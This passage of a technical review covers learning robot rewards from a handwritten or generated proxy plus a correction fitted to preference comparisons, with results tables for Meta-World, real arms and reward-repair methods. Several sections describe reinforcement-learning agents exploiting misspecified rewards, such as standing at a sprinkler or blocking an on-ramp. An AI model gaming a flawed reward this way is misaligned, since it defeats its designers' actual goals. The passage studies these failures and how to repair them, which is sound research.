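The limit also means that comparisons can't repair every proxy. The corrections at two steps always differ by less than 2, so if the proxy puts a bad step 2 points above a good one, no set of comparisons can reverse their order. The proxy's scale therefore matters. Cao and colleagues use tabletop distances, which are small numbers in the simulator's units. If a designer multiplied the same distances by 100, the correction would have little effect.

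The rest of the training follows PEBBLE but skips its opening exploration phase, because the proxy already gives the arm a reward to learn from. After each batch of comparisons, the program trains three correction networks on all the answers so far and recomputes the stored rewards as the proxy plus the new correction.

### Fine-tuning a reward instead of adding to it

An older way to use prior knowledge is to train a reward network on demonstrations and then fine-tune it on comparisons. On the button task, Cao and colleagues compared this with a residual reward, which keeps the initial reward frozen and adds a learned correction. Both started from a reward learned from 50 demonstrations with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's. After a million steps, the policy with the fine-tuned reward pressed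 the button in 20% of attempts and the policy with the residual reward in 100%.

Fine-tuning did worse here than PEBBLE, which doesn't use the demonstrations and reached about 94% on the same task with 5,000 comparisons.

Cao and colleagues blame the change of loss function between the two stages. The losses have gradients of different sizes and directions, so the switch can destabilise training. Fine-tuning may also have overwritten what the network had learned from the demonstrations wherever the comparisons gave no guidance, which can't happen to a frozen proxy. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it covers a single task. A lower learning rate, or a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained reward, might have made fine-tuning work. The 100% result also isn't typical of the residual method with a reward learned from demonstrations. In a separate test on the button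 task with half the usual number of comparisons, the method reached 71%.

### Faster learning than from preferences alone

The main experiments use Meta-World, a standard collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The 2025 version of the paper reports results on five tasks, with five training runs per method and a simulated teacher that makes no mistakes.

The table gives the 2025 success rates for PEBBLE, for the residual method with hand-to-object distance as its proxy, and for a policy trained on the true reward. Each rate is an average over all of training, so it depends on how early a method learns as well as on how good its final policy is.

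| Task | PEBBLE | Proxy and correction | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 70.6% | 86.6% | 91.4% |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 28.2% | 48.8% | 79.8% |
| Open a window | 84.4% | 87.6% | 92.0% |
| Unlock a door | 73.7% | 78.7% | 90.6% |
| Open a door | 64.9% | 79.8% | 91.2% |
| Average | 64.4% | 76.3% | 89.0% |

On average, the proxy closed about half the gap between learning from preferences and learning from the true reward. The gains were small on the window and the lock, where PEBBLE already learned quickly, and large on the other three tasks.

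These averages don't show how much the correction contributed. On the door lock task, Cao and colleagues also trained policies on the proxies alone, and none succeeded more than 60% of the time, while adding the correction raised success to 100%. The evidence for the correction is weaker on the other four tasks, because policies could often learn them without any comparisons from a fuller proxy that also rewards moving the object to its target.

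The experiments with camera images are a cleaner test. In them, the program has no access to the object's position after it moves, so the proxy can only reward bringing the hand to where the object started. Policies trained on this proxy alone almost never succeeded at pressing the button or sweeping the puck. For sweeping, preferences alone did almost as badly, with an average success rate of 1.6% over training. The proxy and the correction together reached 44.9%, and this gain can't come from a proxy that already solved the task.

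The residual method also improved two other preference-based methods, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net. SURF uses data augmentation and semi-supervised learning to get more from a small set of comparisons. Meta-Reward-Net accounts for the policy's performance when training the reward model. Results were weaker with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns only from the current policy's experience. On the sweeping task, success rose from about 10% to 20% after three million steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used PPO in their less successful tests of the same correction.

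The proxies had an advantage that a designer's proxies might lack in practice. The button task's true reward also increases with closeness to the button, so the distance proxy agrees with the simulated teacher on many pairs before any correction is learned. A teacher who cared only about pressing the button would agree with the proxy less often.

### Fewer comparisons

The full budget in the 2025 experiments was 10,000 comparisons. Cao and colleagues reduced it by asking about fewer pairs each time or by asking less often. These are the success rates at the end of training, again with the hand-to-object proxy:

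| Task | Comparisons | Schedule | PEBBLE | Proxy and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 5,000 | 25 every 5,000 steps | 38.0% | 94.3% |
| Button | 5,000 | 25 every 5,000 steps | 93.6% | 99.0% |
| Button | 2,000 | 10 every 5,000 steps | 85.3% | 98.0% |
| Button | 1,000 | 5 every 5,000 steps | 59.0% | 96.0% |
| Button | 2,500 | 50 every 20,000 steps | 54.6% | 92.6% |

Christiano and colleagues' contractors made about 1,000 comparisons an hour, so the difference between 59% and 96% could determine whether a person can train the arm in a morning.

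The last row shows that the timing of comparisons matters too. PEBBLE did far worse with 2,500 comparisons in large, infrequent batches than with 2,000 in small, frequent ones. This fits the coverage problem, since a longer interval gives the policy more time to exploit errors in the learned reward for behaviour that nobody has compared yet. The residual method lost only about five points from the same change, presumably because the proxy still rewarded moving the hand toward the button between batches.

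The flat results with a proxy call for some caution, because the method turns into training on the proxy alone as the number of comparisons falls toward zero. With a good enough proxy, any budget would look sufficient. Showing results on the button task with no comparisons alongside these would indicate how many of the remaining 1,000 comparisons were needed.

### Wrong answers

On the button task, Cao and colleagues tested two of the imperfect teachers from Lee and colleagues' benchmark. The first chooses between clips with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly when their returns are similar. With this teacher, average success over training was 75.1% for PEBBLE and 85.8% with the hand-to-object proxy, close to the figures for a perfect teacher.

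The second teacher gives the wrong answer to one question in ten, no matter how obvious the right answer is. With this teacher, average success fell sharply, to 18.4% for PEBBLE and 34.1% with the proxy. Cao and colleagues conclude that their method still depends heavily on correct feedback.

The difference probably comes from which pairs the teacher gets wrong. The true reward can reach 10 points per step, so 50-step clips often differ by dozens of points. The Bradley-Terry teacher is right 95% of the time when clips differ by just 3 points, so nearly all its mistakes are on close pairs, where a wrong answer does little harm.

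The other teacher also gets the obvious pairs wrong. If 10% of the answers are wrong, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the reward model predicts 90% agreement for every pair, however different the clips are. That corresponds to a return gap of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Under the distance proxy, a clip with the hand on the button leads one with the hand 0.3 away by 15 points, so the wrong labels train the correction to cancel most of a lead that was right. Assuming in the formula that some answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues did, would reduce this effect, but the loss that Cao and colleagues use does not include that assumption.

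### Volunteers and a real arm

Volunteers replaced the simulated teacher in one small experiment on the window task. They made 20 judgements after every 10,000 steps for the first 200,000 steps, or 400 in total. The policy with a proxy, here the distance from the window to its target position, did better than PEBBLE.

This is weak evidence about people. The window task was the one on which PEBBLE did best with simulated labels. Cao and colleagues also asked the volunteers to avoid declaring ties and, when unsure, to use the true return shown on the screen, which a designer with a real task would not have. The volunteers sometimes chose against the displayed return, but it could still have biased their choices toward the true reward on close pairs.

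Cao and colleagues also transferred policies to a Franka arm, a widely used research robot. They trained three policies per method in simulation and tested each for 20 episodes on the real arm:

| Task | Training steps | PEBBLE | Proxy and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a cube | 50,000 | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| Reach a cube | 150,000 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Push a cube | 600,000 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Push a cube | 800,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
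| Pick up a cube and move it | 600,000 | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| Pick up a cube and move it | 800,000 | 0.0% | 95.0% |

Each success rate comes from 60 episodes, so a difference of five percentage points is three episodes, and the final results for reaching and pushing are practically ties. But PEBBLE never succeeded at the third task, which Cao and colleagues call Pick-and-Reach, while the proxy for bringing the hand to the cube was enough to get the arm started. An arm that rarely touches the cube produces few clips that show what to do with it, so the proxy probably made the comparisons more instructive here.

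Training did not use the real arm, and no person compared its movements. A program computed all the preferences from a known true reward, half of which is for keeping the hand near the cube. The proxy for pushing and picking is the negative of the same hand-to-cube distance. The experiment therefore shows that the policies transfer from simulation to hardware, but not that people could have corrected the proxy by watching a robot.

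### When language models write the proxy

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) uses the same kind of sum but automates both parts. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes the proxy as code from a description of the task and its variables. For sweeping a cube into a hole, for example, it added a reward for the cube being near the hole to a reward for the hand being near the cube, much like the handwritten proxies of Cao and colleagues. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, then compares short video clips.

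Several times during training, the language model writes four new versions of the proxy, and the program keeps the one that agrees with the most labels so far. This is quick because it doesn't require a new policy for each version. Choosing by labels can also catch mistakes that a measure of task completion would miss. In a task where the robot hammers a nail, a reward based mostly on how far the nail goes in can lead the robot to strike it with the handle. The nail still moves, but a judge comparing videos can mark the behaviour as worse.

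The correction network takes images, so it can respond to things that the code doesn't measure, such as the shape of a cloth. Ni and colleagues also ask the vision-language model to score the progress visible in each frame, and they train the network to distribute its rewards over a clip in roughly the same proportions. These scores help separate the useful steps in a clip from the rest, which a single comparison can't do. Across seven Meta-World tasks, a policy trained on only the learned part of the reward succeeded in an average of 59% of attempts with the scores and 42% without them. The program limits the proxy and the correction to between −0.5 and 0.5 each, so neither can overwhelm the other.

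The strongest evidence for the combination comes from training on each part separately. These are final success rates, averaged over three runs:

| Task | Code alone | Learned from images alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.3% | 8.7% | 100.0% |
| Turn a dial | 89.0% | 36.0% | 98.0% |
| Hammer a nail | 54.0% | 49.3% | 98.0% |
| Insert a peg | 88.0% | 36.0% | 100.0% |
| Average of seven tasks | 83.4% | 59.0% | 99.0% |

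A policy trained on the benchmark's own detailed reward averaged 99.3%, so the automated reward did practically as well. The automated reward needed 500 labels per Meta-World task. RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns a whole reward from a vision-language model's comparisons of single images, averaged 56.8% with 5,000 labels.

On three tasks with cloth, rope and water, the learned part did better than the code, and the sum of the two was again best. Using a more capable model for one part didn't make the other part unnecessary. On the hammer task, replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.4 raised the success rate of the code alone from 54.0% to 54.7%. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge raised the success rate of the learned part alone from 49.3% to 62.6%.

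Ni and colleagues describe the process as free of human involvement, but their experimental setup gave it some help. Before the main training, they choose the first proxy by training policies on candidates and comparing how well those policies complete the task, which requires a program that can recognise success. They also make the arm invisible in the images and start the robot's hand near the object. The close start makes exploration easier, so the results are weaker evidence about whether a proxy can guide an arm that starts far away.

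The labels were surprisingly poor for such good results. The vision-language model picked the clip that came closer to completing the task in 51.5% of pairs, picked the other clip in 15.0% and was undecided on the rest. The program discards undecided answers when it trains the correction, so about 23% of the usable labels were wrong. That is more than twice the 10% error rate that cut average success to 34.1% in Cao and colleagues' test with the hand-to-object proxy.

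The likely explanation is again that mistakes on close pairs do less harm. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, asked five vision-language models to compare frames from a single demonstration. The models' answers were correct 61.5% of the time when the frames were at most five steps apart, and 97.1% of the time when they were 11 to 20 steps apart. The mistakes of a simulated teacher that flips labels regardless of difficulty may therefore do more harm than those of a real judge with the same overall error rate.

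Ni and colleagues also trained policies in simulations of five real set-ups, then ran them on UR5 arms. As with the Franka arm, all the learning happened in simulation. Over twenty trials per task, the arm opened a drawer 90% of the time, turned a dial 70% of the time and hammered a nail 80% of the time. The best competing method on each task succeeded 80%, 45% and 35% of the time, respectively.

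### Using a proxy only at the start

Wu and colleagues use a proxy reward for exploration and then discard it. A vision-language model writes this rough reward from measurable distances, and the policy trains on it while the same kind of model compares the resulting images. Once the return under the rough reward stops rising, the policy switches to a reward learned entirely from the comparisons. Short bursts of random movement then keep the behaviour varied.

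This design lets the proxy help only by leading the robot to behaviour worth comparing, whereas in a residual model it can also help as part of the final reward. Even so, the benefit is large. With simulated labels that imitate a vision-language model's mistakes, learning with neither the proxy nor random bursts ended at 24.8% success. Starting with the proxy raised this to 67.0%, random bursts alone raised it to 73.6%, and the two together raised it to 88.3%. Random bursts were therefore at least as useful as the proxy by the end. Halfway through training, however, the proxy alone was ahead of random bursts alone, at 39.8% against 26.1%, and the combination had already reached 92.7%.

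Across six Meta-World tasks with labels from a real vision-language model, the full method averaged 88.9%. Training only on a reward written by the model averaged 63.4%, and RL-VLM-F averaged 65.1%. PEBBLE averaged 51.4%, even though it received error-free labels from the true reward. Wu and colleagues also select pairs that the model can probably tell apart, so the proxy doesn't account for the whole lead.

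Discarding the proxy removes any errors that the comparisons failed to correct, but it also removes the parts of the proxy that were accurate. On the window task, the written reward alone reached 87.7%, slightly above the full method's 84.9%. Wu and colleagues note that a distance-based reward suits this task especially well, and a residual model would have kept that reward. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Ni and colleagues compare against the method of Cao and colleagues, so there is no direct measurement of whether keeping the proxy is better than dropping it.

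Wu and colleagues, however, trained on a physical robot from the start. Their arm practised opening a drawer, opening a window and pushing a ball. A person reset the objects between attempts, and a vision-language model made the comparisons. Training converged after 720 comparisons for the drawer, 660 for the window and 500 for the ball. A safe working area and a small penalty for pushing against obstacles kept the arm from using too much force while it explored, so the learned reward still needed a handwritten term.

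## Why did the same idea fail on other control tasks, and what repaired it?

The residual method compares runs of its own policy, so when the proxy leads that policy to behave badly, the runs may not include any better behavior. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got much better results on four such tasks by comparing the trained policy with a different one, and by changing what the correction learns from the resulting preferences.

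### Four tasks with known reward hacking

Three of the tasks come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which introduced nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments. Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the fourth environment, the Atari game Riverraid, with a tomato-watering grid from a 2017 collection of small safety tests, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did the same.

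| Task | True reward | Proxy | What a policy trained on the proxy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Balances health, the economy and the political cost of lockdowns | Leaves out the political cost | Keeps strict lockdowns even when few people are infected |
| Insulin | Low health risk for a patient with type 1 diabetes | Low spending on insulin and hospital visits | Cuts costs at the expense of the patient's health |
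| Traffic | Short average commute | High average speed | Blocks the on-ramp with self-driving cars |
| Tomato grid | A reward for the first visit to each tomato | The same, plus a reward for standing at the sprinkler | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there |

In the pandemic task, the controller sees test results but not the true number of infections, and it raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions at each of 192 steps. In the insulin task, the controller chooses a dose every five minutes from the last four hours of readings and doses, and a full run of 5,760 doses covers 20 days. Pan and colleagues describe the insulin task with health risk as the proxy reward and cost as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues, and later Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, made health the true reward and cost the proxy.

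Whether a proxy does harm can depend on the learner. In the traffic task, Pan and colleagues found that small neural networks rewarded for average speed learned to merge onto the highway, slightly slowing the other cars. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp, which earned a higher proxy reward. In Riverraid, a proxy that rewarded staying alive and not shooting worked well, although the true reward was the game score. Agents that flew better survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints.

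The traffic task also shows how much a correlation depends on the behaviour used to measure it. Speed correlated positively with the true reward under Laidlaw and colleagues' simulated human driving, but in their version of the task, Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for policies being trained on the proxy.

### How the correction got stuck in the tomato grid

The grid has nine tomatoes, and a run lasts 100 steps. The residual method starts by training a policy on the proxy alone, and this policy heads for the sprinkler. Three tomatoes lie on the way. The policy waters more of these in some runs than in others, and the simulated teacher prefers the runs with more watered tomatoes.

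The correction therefore raises the reward for those three squares. This strengthens the next policy's incentive to stay in that part of the grid, so its runs cover the same tomatoes and the next comparisons raise the same rewards again. The agent never tries the tomatoes in the top half of the grid, and more comparisons don't help because they all come from the same small area.

The teacher's answers are right, since watering three tomatoes is better than watering one. But nearly every run ends at the sprinkler, so the agent probably learns little from the answers about whether it should go there at all.

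Given this analysis, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues guess that Cao and colleagues' proxy, unlike their own, "induces a policy that makes meaningful progress toward the true objective". The detailed evidence comes only from the tomato grid, the easiest task to interpret, but they suspect that the failures on the other tasks have similar causes.

Even in the grid, the proxy leads to some progress, because the agent can water three tomatoes on its way to the sprinkler. But once there, it has no easy next step. It would have to cross the grid to find another tomato, whereas a robot hand resting on a button can press it with a small random movement.

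The size of the rewards may also have contributed. In Laidlaw and colleagues' settings, the proxies vary little under ordinary behaviour, with standard deviations of 0.05 in the grid and insulin tasks, 0.08 in the pandemic task and 0.0002 in the traffic task. The residual method allows corrections of up to 1 per step. If Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the same scale, even a small error in the correction could outweigh the traffic proxy, and the method would behave much like learning from scratch. The distances in Cao and colleagues' proxy were larger relative to this limit, so the proxy would have kept more influence.

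### Learning from scratch gets stuck on one tomato

A reward model that starts without a proxy fails differently. After about 1,800 comparisons in the grid, its training data included many pairs in which the teacher preferred the run that visited more tomatoes. The model learned to reward every entry into a tomato square, although the true reward counts only the first visit. The policy trained on it then stayed at a single tomato.

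The teacher's answers so far fit either rule. Distinguishing the rules would require comparisons of runs in which the agent returns to a tomato it has already watered. A policy stuck on one tomato produces such runs, which may be why performance in the grid kept falling and recovering as comparisons accumulated.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as a case of rewarding a means as an end, a problem that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. That paper's main example has three states: a starting state with no reward, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal state with a large reward. The goal always leads back to the start, and leaving the start takes a long time.

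Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the start succeeds with probability 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on earns an average true reward of

$$\frac{0.01\times(100-1)}{1.02}\approx 0.97$$

per step. Now suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate step 5 instead of −1. Completing the cycle earns an average of about 1.03 under the learned reward, but staying at the intermediate step earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever, with a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

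This error is so damaging in this task because the agent can't return to the valuable state often and can easily remain in a state that is useful only as a way to get there. Marklund and colleagues find the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there.

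People's comparisons can cause this error even with unlimited data. Suppose people compare single moves from the same state and prefer the one that leads somewhere more promising. If the program assumes they are comparing immediate rewards, it learns each state's *value*, the future reward available from it, as if that were the reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that in the three-state example, the best policy under this learned reward has the lowest possible true return.

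The simulated teacher in the tomato grid didn't judge that way, because it added up the true rewards over whole runs. The mistake there more likely came from too little variety in the runs.

### Comparing the trained policy with a reference policy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their repair method *Preference-Based Reward Repair*. Like the residual method, it keeps the proxy fixed and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, a policy trains on the corrected reward, and the teacher compares its runs with those of a *reference policy*, an existing policy that may perform poorly. The program then fits a new correction to all the teacher's comparisons so far.

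The reference policy for the pandemic task was trained to imitate past government strategies, the one for insulin a few demonstrations by a standard insulin controller, and the one for traffic a few demonstrations by a model of human driving. The reference policy for the tomato grid waters only three tomatoes, none of them on the way to the sprinkler.

The program takes the same number of runs from each of the two policies and asks about every pairing of a run from one with a run from the other. In the traffic task and the grid, 19 runs from each policy give 361 comparisons per round. The pandemic task uses 79 runs from each. The 361 comparisons cover only 38 different runs, but a person would still have to answer every question.

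In the first round in the grid, the teacher usually compares a run that waters the reference policy's tomatoes with one that ends at the sprinkler, so the teacher's answer directly concerns the proxy's mistake.

### Why the method lowers rewards instead of raising them

Better comparisons are only part of the repair. If the teacher prefers the reference run but the proxy ranks the sprinkler run higher, the correction can raise the reference run's return, lower the sprinkler run's, or do both. The standard loss does not favor any of these options.

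Suppose the proxy gives standing at the sprinkler a return of 2, copying the reference policy 1, and watering every tomato 1.5. The teacher has compared only the first two behaviours and prefers the reference policy. To make the model predict this answer with probability 0.73, the correction has to shift the difference in return by 2. If each behaviour has its own correction, ordinary gradient steps split this shift equally:

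| Behaviour | Proxy | After the standard loss | After lowering only the sprinkler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing at the sprinkler | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Copying the reference policy | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Watering every tomato | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With the standard loss, the next policy copies the reference policy. If the correction lowers only the sprinkler's return, the next policy tries to water every tomato, even though that behaviour has not yet appeared in any comparison. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the standard loss with their reference comparisons in the grid, the agent learned to visit the same three tomatoes as the reference policy and did not explore the right side of the grid.

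Their loss adds two penalties to prevent this:

$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde R+g)+\frac{\lambda}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(A)^2+g(B)^2\big]+\frac{\lambda}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}g(\text{preferred run})^2.$$

Here $g(A)$ is the discounted sum of the corrections over run $A$. The set $D^+$ contains the pairs that the original proxy ranks the same way the teacher does, and $D^-$ contains the other pairs. As before, $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss.

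The penalty on $D^+$ discourages changes to either run when the proxy already ranks the pair correctly. When the proxy ranks the pair incorrectly, the penalty on $D^-$ discourages changes only to the preferred run, so the correction mostly lowers the return of the worse run, which carries no penalty.

This works best when the proxy is *optimistic*, meaning it never gives less than the true reward. The agent then tries behaviour that the proxy overrates, the comparisons lower the reward for that behaviour, and the agent moves on to the next most promising one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known examples of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high.

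They also construct a one-step task where this is very efficient. The proxy ranks a bad option first and the best option second, and the reference policy picks another option that is better than the bad one. A single comparison rules out the bad option and leaves the best one on top. With 100 options, a learner that compares random pairs would need 50 comparisons on average to test the bad one.

But the same tendency to leave rewards unchanged can stop the repair too early. Suppose the proxy gives a return of 1.5 for watering six tomatoes and only 1.2 for watering all nine. Once the correction has lowered the sprinkler's return, the agent waters six. The reference policy waters three. The teacher and the proxy both rank six above three, so the teacher's answers don't change the correction, and the agent never tries to water the remaining tomatoes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an abstract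 example of this failure.

The penalties fade so that the teacher's answers can override the assumption of optimism. The experiments set the penalty weight to $\lambda = 10/|D^+|$, which is 1 with ten agreeing pairs and 0.01 with a thousand. The penalties also lose relative weight because they are averages, while the cross-entropy loss grows with the number of comparisons. One drawback is that $\lambda$ shrinks only when the teacher agrees with the original proxy, so the penalties last longer for a proxy that keeps getting the order wrong, even though it may need the most correction.

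### A guarantee with strong assumptions

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. They also prove a regret bound, but only for a version with extra exploration that the main experiments did not use.

The theorem assumes that the teacher has already compared every pair of runs that the unchanged trained policy and the reference policy can produce, and that the repaired reward agrees with every answer. The trained policy is optimal under that reward, so the reward never ranks a reference run above one of the trained policy's runs. The teacher therefore can't have preferred a reference run. If no run of the trained policy is truly worse than any run of the reference policy, its average can't be worse.

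This also requires an error-free teacher who judges runs by their regret, a reward model that assumes such a teacher, training that always finds the best policy, and penalties in the loss that fade to zero.

These assumptions are strong. Suppose the reference policy acts at random and, very rarely, produces a perfect run. The teacher would have to compare that run with every run of the trained policy. For the trained policy never to lose, all its runs would have to be perfect too. The assumptions would then guarantee an optimal policy, not just one better than random.

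The experiments don't meet these conditions. Their teacher compares total rewards and sometimes makes mistakes, each round includes at most 79 runs per policy, and neural networks don't reliably find the best policy. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing. It suggests why the comparisons with a reference policy should help, but the evidence that they do comes from the experiments.

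### What the repair achieved

In the main experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran each method with three random seeds and used a simulated teacher whose preferences followed Bradley-Terry probabilities. They scaled the scores so that 0 matches the reference policy and 1 matches a policy trained on the true reward, and they cut off scores below −1.

After two reward updates, the repair method performed much better than every alternative in the pandemic, insulin and grid tasks. By the end, it matched or beat the alternatives and outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. It was also more stable in the grid, traffic and pandemic tasks, where other methods often got worse after more comparisons. Stability matters because a designer who can't measure the true reward wouldn't know which round's policy to keep.

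Three runs is a small sample for results that vary this much, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added six more, usually with fewer rounds. They dropped the two best and two worst of the nine runs and averaged the other five. In every task except traffic, the repair method beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round, which is fairly easy to do when there are several rounds. More convincingly, the repair method's average was never below any alternative's in any of the four tasks from the second round on.

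Traffic was the exception throughout. There, learning a reward from scratch and combining the new loss with existing ways of correcting the proxy both did as well after two updates. This may be because blocking the ramp is such an obvious mistake that it can be detected with several kinds of comparison.

Both parts of the method mattered in the other tasks. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the reference comparisons but used the standard loss, returns were lower and less stable in all four tasks. The residual method with the new loss still learned more slowly than the full repair method in every task except traffic.

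The benefit of each penalty varied by task. Removing one of them made no clear difference in the grid or traffic tasks. In the pandemic task, removing the penalty for changing correctly ranked pairs did more harm. In the insulin task, removing the penalty for raising the preferred run was worse. This is surprising because that penalty assumes the proxy is optimistic, and the insulin proxy gives too little reward to healthy but expensive treatments, so the penalty must help there for some other reason.

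The quality of the reference policy mattered much less. A randomly initialised policy worked about as well as the usual ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the important factor is how well the reference policy's behaviour covers what the trained policy leaves out. A designer may therefore not need demonstrations to use the method, although doing at least as well as a random policy is a weak guarantee.

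Replacing half the reference comparisons with comparisons between runs of the trained policy made early results worse in the grid and pandemic tasks, and performance in the insulin task declined later. The pandemic policy eventually did better with the mixture, so comparing a policy's own runs may become useful once it has stopped making its worst mistakes.

More exploration wasn't a good substitute for the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave the exploration phase from PEBBLE to the learner that had no proxy, then added a bonus for visiting states where its reward model was uncertain. The repair method still had better early results in every task except traffic. They suggest that broad exploration is less useful when most unfamiliar behaviour is bad. For example, an insulin controller can try many harmful treatments without learning much about good treatment.

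New policies trained on the repaired rewards from different random seeds could also reach close to the best returns in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. In the HalfCheetah experiment, by contrast, learned rewards often failed to train a second policy. Training for longer than during the repair gave the same or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, much longer training eventually lowered the true return, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for only as many steps as each policy received during the repair.

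All these results use simulated labels. In the grid, making the teacher slightly noisier had no visible effect, but halving its sensitivity to differences in return lowered performance. With that sensitivity halved, a teacher that labeled a pair correctly 90% of the time does so only 75% of the time. No experiment tested whether people could compare 192 steps of lockdown policy, or a third of a 20-day insulin treatment, even this reliably.

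### Staying near the reference policy instead

A designer who has a reference policy could also keep the proxy unchanged and, without collecting comparisons, use Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for moving away from the reference policy. But with a strong penalty, the learned policy tends to keep the reference policy's weaknesses, while with a weak one it can exploit the proxy again.

How well this works depends heavily on the reference policy. In the tomato grid, Laidlaw and colleagues started from a policy trained on the true reward and made it act at random 10% of the time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rearranged the tomatoes and used a reference policy that waters three of the nine. A policy that stays close to that reference policy will leave most of the other six dry.

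Both studies used the same reference policy for the pandemic task. Laidlaw and colleagues' best penalty closed only 21% of the gap between that policy and one trained on the true reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave this approach an advantage by using the true reward to choose the type and strength of the penalty, but their repair method still did better. The penalty also did worse than repair when they combined it with a reward learned from comparisons, either from scratch or as a correction to the proxy, and when they replaced the reference policy after each round with the latest trained policy. Repair therefore makes more sense when the available policy is poor but useful for comparison.

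### Showing the agent a better action

People can also supply the missing behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) show a person a short stretch of the agent's behaviour. The person can pick a moment and name a better action, or leave the stretch alone if it looks fine. In the tomato grid, someone could point the agent away from the sprinkler and toward a tomato it has never visited.

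The method estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return of each action, and chooses the action with the highest estimate. If a person recommends action $a^L$, the program minimises

$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+\ell(a^L,a)\big]-Q(s,a^L),$$

where $\ell$ is zero for the recommended action and a fixed margin for every other. Suppose the estimate is 5 for going left and 3 for going up, the person recommends up, and the margin is 1. The loss is then $5+1-3=3$, and it reaches zero only when going up leads by at least 1.

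In each round, the program first fits the policy to the collected corrections, then trains it on the proxy reward while still applying this loss. In states without a correction, the program uses the agent's own earlier choices as provisional labels. This keeps the policy from changing too quickly and reduces the number of corrections needed.

Jiang and colleagues labelled at most 1% of the agent's steps. These are average scores in three Atari games, with a trained program standing in for the person and the larger of two budgets for corrections:

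| Game | Proxy alone | Corrections alone | Both | Simulated labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 2.0 | 25.0 | 61.5 | 66.1 |
| Hero | 19,414 | 13,259 | 23,344 | 26,866 |
| Seaquest | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |

Combining the two was clearly better than using either alone, and in Seaquest the agent even outscored its labeller. However, the Atari labellers had trained on the same kind of reward that served as the proxy, so these results are better evidence that corrections speed up learning than that they can fix a misleading reward.

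A simulated highway gives better evidence on misleading rewards, because the labeller's reward differed from most of the proxies, one of which penalised only crashes. With 1,500 corrections, the agent drove about as well as its labeller under each proxy, while training on the proxies alone gave unstable and often poor results. The method also still worked well when fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random.

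In a small test with real people, 500 corrections combined with the crash penalty produced a fast car that crashed in 22% of runs. Imitating the corrections without the penalty produced a slightly slower car that crashed in 41% of runs, so the proxy helped, although neither car was safe.

People need to know more to give corrections than to make comparisons. Someone may easily see that one patient's glucose is healthier than another's without knowing what dose to give at a particular moment. The method also requires a finite list of actions, so it would apply to the pandemic and tomato tasks but would need changes for insulin doses or the acceleration of cars. No experiment compares it with reward repair on the same tasks.

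Corrections also change the agent's choices without changing the proxy, so a new policy trained on Jiang and colleagues' proxy would need the corrections again. A new policy can train on a repaired reward without further human help.

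## How much does the choice of proxy change final performance?

A better proxy mostly sped up learning on the robot tasks that Cao and colleagues tried. With enough comparisons, even a proxy that rewarded the arm for staying away from a button produced a policy that pressed it every time. This is evidence against the idea that their method worked because its proxies led the policy toward the true objective, although it comes from tasks that preferences alone can nearly solve.

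### Handwritten, generated and imitated proxies

The latest version of the residual reward paper compares handwritten, generated and imitation proxies, each with a learned correction. For arm tasks, the handwritten proxy is the negative sum of the distances from hand to object and from object to target. For walking robots, it rewards an upright torso. GPT-5 wrote the generated proxies after reading each task's source code. The imitation proxies were learned from demonstrations using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning.

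All three generally learned faster than PEBBLE, but their order changed with the task:

| Tasks | Handwritten | Generated | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, with object positions | Close to the best | Best and fastest | Slightly worse |
| Four-legged walking | Faster than generated | Slowest of the three | Highest return, but variable |
| Arm, with camera images | Better than PEBBLE | Better than handwritten | Best |

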